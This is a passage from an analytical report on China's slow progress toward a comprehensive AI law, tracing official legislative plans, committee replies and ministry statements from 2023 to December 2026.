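Wang built on his 2024 speech in an article for the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026), published on 20 April, reports that the article sets new priorities but is also consistent with his earlier thinking. The clearest difference is the emphasis on risk. In 2024 he warned against exaggerating the dangers of AI, while MLex's headline on the 2026 article mentions mounting new risks.

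MLex does not report that Wang had dropped the phased approach or called for an immediate statute. The shift may still matter, because his case for patience rested partly on the early risks being manageable, and waiting does more harm if the risks are growing. But it could equally lead to additional narrow rules on particular dangers, so it is weak evidence that he wanted a comprehensive law sooner.

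### Conditions for ending the delay

Zhi gave the most explicit conditions for a unified law, telling Legal Daily that the timing depends on how well lawmakers understand AI's development, its use in industry, and the current rules and regulators. He expected China to start with separate laws for separate fields and pass a unified one when conditions were ripe. He said court cases and local experiments would provide the experience needed to write it, and that a law written too early might contain only empty principles.

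These conditions are reasonable, but it would be hard to tell when China had met them. Zhi did not say how much understanding would be enough. The first condition is especially hard to meet because AI keeps changing, and the systems lawmakers understand today may be outdated by the time a bill passes. Zhi listed work for the next three to five years, including liability and data rules, but did not say that a unified law would follow.

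Drafters can deal with some of this uncertainty in the law itself. The third version of the model law, released in March 2025, includes a mechanism for regularly assessing and adjusting policy. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that legislation should concentrate on a top-level framework that sets out the values everyone in the industry must take seriously, which bodies make which decisions, and the procedures they follow. Such a law would require less knowledge of future technology than a detailed code. It would also closely resemble the general law that Wang described.

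Wang's reasons for waiting would stop applying at different times, if at all. The lack of consensus would end once the main ministries and lawmakers agree on a draft. Rivalry with the United States could justify delay indefinitely, since it has no obvious end. The variety of AI uses is permanent, but it is a reason to keep the general law short rather than postpone it.

Yao goes further than Wang. He thinks a comprehensive law is not the best path and prefers to keep adjusting the existing rules by "moving fast in small steps", which would justify delaying one indefinitely. Wang, by contrast, described what a general AI law should contain and how it should fit with other laws, so he probably expected China to pass one eventually. A China Daily commentary in April 2026 likewise took the "interim" label on the generative AI rules as a sign that a more comprehensive law could follow as the technology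 matured.

Wang's case is therefore best understood as an argument for a temporary delay, with no clear test for when the delay should end. Officials could have used it to justify starting to draft in 2025 or waiting until 2030. After the 2024 speech, Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years. The first two of those years passed without one, although by May 2026 the Standing Committee had called for drafting as well as research in its annual plan.

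## The AI law in official legislative plans, 2023–2026

The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the draft and called more generally for legislation on the healthy development of AI, and in May 2026 it called for that legislation to be "comprehensive". The Standing Committee's plans have changed less. They refer to the "healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展), which could mean one statute or several, and the subject was in the same backup tier in 2026 as in 2024.

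### 2023: a draft law in the cabinet's plan

The Standing Committee released its 2023 legislative plan, which had no AI law, on 29 May, as NPC Observer reported. The State Council released its plan on 6 June. According to Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), the State Council would prepare a draft AI law for the legislature to review, but the timeline was unclear.

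The State Council divides its bills into those it intends to submit that year (拟提请) and those it is preparing to submit (预备提请). The AI law was in the "preparing" group in 2023 and 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024). The State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), an annex to the 2025 plan, lists 16 numbered bills in the first group, each with the ministries responsible for drafting it. It lists the 25 titles in the second group in a single sentence, without drafters.

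Plans to prepare a bill are often misread as promises to submit it, or even to pass it. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's note, made the same forecast for 2024. The State Council submitted no draft in either year.

Bills can stay at this stage for years even after a ministry has written a full draft. The culture ministry sent a draft law on cultural industries to the State Council, China's cabinet, in 2019, and the State Council was still "preparing to submit" it in 2025. Health officials circulated drafts of a law on pharmacists in 2017, 2020 and 2021, but in 2026 it was still a backup project in the Standing Committee's plan. A revision of the Teachers Law, which the education ministry submitted in October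 2022, advanced from a backup project in 2023 to the list for first review in 2026. These three cases are too few to show a typical wait, but all had a full draft by 2023, and there is no sign that the AI law did.

The Standing Committee's five-year plan followed in September 2023. It had more numbered projects than all but one earlier plan, according to NPC Observer (2023), but none was on AI. *February 2025* (Changhao, 2025) describes AI as a research project in the plan, although it is not in Category III with the other research subjects. The plan named no AI bill and no sponsor for one.

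A law can progress quickly even if its entry in the plan is vague. The plan didn't name a law on Antarctic activities either, and the environment committee treated that law as part of a general aim to improve foreign-related legislation. Changhao reported that the committee had finished a draft during the previous term. By 2026, the Standing Committee was reviewing the bill. An AI law could move just as fast if a draft were finished first.

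### The first committee reply

In 2023, Fang Lan and other delegates from Shaanxi submitted a bill asking for an AI law to protect basic rights, regulate ethics, set up oversight and strengthen international cooperation. The education and science committee's report on the bill, which the Standing Committee approved on 29 December 2023, shows that work on the law was still at an early stage. It mentions only preliminary research by the ministries, not a draft. The committee also pointed to local AI regulations that Shanghai and Shenzhen had passed in 2022.

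The committee grouped the AI law with nine other projects that it wanted included in a legislative plan once conditions were ripe. It hoped to see those nine in either a five-year or an annual plan but mentioned only an annual plan for the AI law, probably because the five-year plan already covered the subject.

### 2024: a backup project and a "framework draft"

AI legislation appeared in an annual plan the following spring. The legislature released the Standing Committee's 2024 plan on 8 May, according to NPC Observer (2024). Changhao reports that the plan included legislation on the "healthy development of AI" as a backup project. The State Council's plan, issued the same month, still listed a "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law". For a year, the two bodies used different names for what was probably the same project.

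Fang Yan (a different person from Fang Lan) and other delegates proposed another AI law in 2024. Their bill emphasised protecting state secrets and preventing espionage that uses AI. In its reply, the education and science committee disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had drawn up a "framework draft".

This is the most specific official information about the drafting so far. Changhao's account doesn't define "framework draft", but the term probably means an outline of the law's structure and main provisions. Other committee replies that year described projects that were further along. The environment ministry had completed a draft law on climate change, and the police ministry was preparing a draft law on detention centres for the State Council to review.

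The reply also shows that "research" and "drafting" can overlap. The science ministry was already drafting in 2024, but the legislature's leaders described the work as research in 2025 and 2026. A change from one word to the other is therefore weak evidence that the work has changed.

### 2025: the named bill disappears

Zhao Leji presented the Standing Committee's annual work report on 8 March 2025. *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025) reports that lawmakers would step up research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data. The Standing Committee planned to deliberate on 34 bills that year. The work report named several laws the committee wanted to make, including one on the private sector and one on finance, but included only research on legislation for AI.

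The State Council then dropped the AI law from both groups in its 2025 plan. In the main text, it called instead for work on legislation for the healthy development of AI, the phrase the legislature had used since 2023. This wording committed the cabinet to less because it did not name a bill. It also fitted the phased approach that commission officials favoured, but the plan gave no reason for the change.

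The NPC Standing Committee finalised its 2025 legislative plan on 18 April. AI legislation was in the backup tier of its 2024 and 2026 plans, and probably of its 2025 plan too.

On 17 June, the official newspaper Legal Daily ran a front-page article about NPC delegates' proposals for an AI law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). Such proposals cannot put a law on the agenda by themselves, but the headline was about building a comprehensive legal framework, so readers could easily have thought the legislature had decided to write the law.

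Delegates submitted 268 legislative bills in 2025. The committees' reports on them at the end of the year contained no meaningful update on the AI law, according to Changhao (2026), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. The science ministry may have made progress that the committee did not disclose, but a year after revealing the framework draft, the committee had not reported a complete draft.

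### March 2026: still research

Zhao Leji's next work report, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026), came on 9 March 2026. According to MLex, it promised to step up research on AI-related legislation. The Chinese wording in Global Times (2026) is 加强人工智能等领域立法研究, "strengthen research on legislation in AI and other fields". Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the newspaper that AI legislation was a problem for the whole world and that lawmakers needed to balance regulation with safeguards.

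Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong said China would accelerate research on legislation for AI and the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft). Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that she wanted to encourage innovation and guard against risks.

The comparison with low-flying aircraft suggests that such a promise commits no one to much. Regulators had recently told an NPC committee that the industry was at a transitional stage and that other countries offered no mature experience to draw on. Changhao inferred that they thought a comprehensive law would be premature. If so, the minister could promise faster research on a law that the responsible regulators did not yet want.

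### May 2026: the two new plans

Both bodies released their plans on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). Legal Daily quotes the State Council's wording as 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI". The State Council also wanted faster work on rules for the things AI depends on, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and for important uses of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) says the list also includes data property rights and supply-chain security.

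The cabinet had called for legislation on the healthy development of AI a year earlier. It now added the word "comprehensive" but did not return to the title "AI Law". It could pursue the general legislation and the narrower rules at the same time.

The NPC Standing Committee's plan changed less than its wording suggests, because its instruction on drafting covers the whole backup tier, not just AI. The plan calls on the "relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting (调研和起草), with review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). The tier names 22 laws to make or revise, including those on blood donation, tourism and mine safety, and then adds four broader subjects, one of which is AI.

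The table gives the main entries in order.

| Date | Document | Wording on AI | Tier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | State Council plan | Draft AI law | Preparing to submit | Caixin |
| 7 September 2023 | Standing Committee five-year plan | "Healthy development of AI" | No numbered project | Changhao |
| 8 May 2024 | Standing Committee plan | "Healthy development of AI" | Backup project | Changhao |
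| May 2024 | State Council plan | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparing to submit | Geopolitechs |
| 8 March 2025 | Standing Committee work report | Intensify research on AI legislation (paraphrase) | None | Cao |
| May 2025 | State Council plan | No AI law among the bills | None | State Council |
| 9 March 2026 | Standing Committee work report | "Strengthen research on legislation in AI and other fields" | None | Global Times |
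| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | "Speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI" | A task, not a named bill | Legal Daily |
| 11 May 2026 | Standing Committee plan | Legislative projects on the "healthy development of AI" | Backup project | NPC Standing Committee |

The Standing Committee planned to continue reviewing 15 bills in 2026 and to begin reviewing 19 more, all of them ahead of AI. Yet AI was ahead of some projects that had seemed more likely to advance. For example, a law to promote the digital economy is a numbered Category II project in the five-year plan, and an NPC committee formed a drafting team for it with 18 other agencies in 2024, but the 2026 annual plan does not list it.

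The plan also lets the Standing Committee schedule an unlisted bill when one is needed to carry out Party decisions, including those on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Officials often describe AI as driving that kind of growth. If the Party leadership wanted an AI law quickly, the law's place in the backup tier would not be much of an obstacle.

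### The 27 May briefing

Huang Wei of the commission and Wu Zeng, a deputy justice minister, spoke at a government press conference on 27 May. Huang described the laws that the legislature planned to make or revise in 2026. The examples in Huanqiu's report include laws on finance, childcare and cross-border corruption, but not AI. All the examples come from the plan's top two tiers, so the omission of the AI law, a backup project, is little evidence of the commission's view of it.

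Wu, speaking for the Justice Ministry, mentioned comprehensive AI legislation. According to one Huanqiu report, she said the government would "speed up" (加快推进) the legislation. A fuller Huanqiu report has "speed up studying and advancing" (加快研究推进). The second version is probably closer to what she said, since someone summarizing is more likely to drop a word than add one. If so, the Justice Ministry was still describing the work partly as research two weeks after the new plans came out.

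Huang also said that work on the next Standing Committee's five-year plan would begin in 2027. If the legislature has not taken up an AI law by then, that plan would be the next regular opportunity to list it as a numbered project with a named sponsor.

### The planning agency's statements

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, spoke about the law twice later in the year. It is unrelated to the Legislative Affairs Commission.

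The evidence for the agency's first statement, on 31 July, is weak. The technology site IT Home reported in a headline that the agency would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law". The article quotes the agency's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, on monitoring AI's risks, issuing early warnings and responding to emergencies, but includes no remark about a law. He may well have made one, but an editor could have supplied the title "AI Law".

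In a clearer statement on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" (基础性综合性) AI legislation, according to Caixin. The legislation would provide the main framework for China's AI laws and regulations. Wang said the government would first sum up its experience of governing AI, and also write rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses.

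The word "foundational" goes a little further than the State Council's plan, because it suggests a general law that narrower rules would be based on, not just separate measures. But Wang was speaking for a cabinet agency, which cannot schedule a bill in the legislature, and he gave no date.

### Who is drafting, and what has no date

The last official source to name a lead drafter was the reply to the 2024 delegate bill, which named the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry may still have that role. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan refers only to "relevant parties", and that year's public statements came from the Justice Ministry and the planning agency. The Justice Ministry coordinates the government's legislative work and can draft laws itself, which explains its involvement. The planning agency's two statements suggest that it is involved too, but do not show that it has taken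 over as lead drafter.

No ministry appears to have published an official draft by early December 2026. Scholars continued to write their own, and Caixin reported in October on a proposed AI law from Zhejiang University.

On 4 November, the Council of Chairpersons met to prepare bills for the Standing Committee, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention an AI law. The only AI item was a decision to approve an agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization. The agreement is a treaty about an international body, not domestic AI legislation.

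No agenda for the Standing Committee's December session appears to have come out by 5 December. The session could still take up an AI law, but that would be surprising because the law is a backup project with no known complete draft.

Officials have given no date for any of the remaining steps. The lead drafter must finish a full text, the State Council must approve it, and the Council of Chairpersons must put it on the agenda for a first review. The science ministry's framework draft is also undated, but it existed by the time the committee replied to the 2024 bill.
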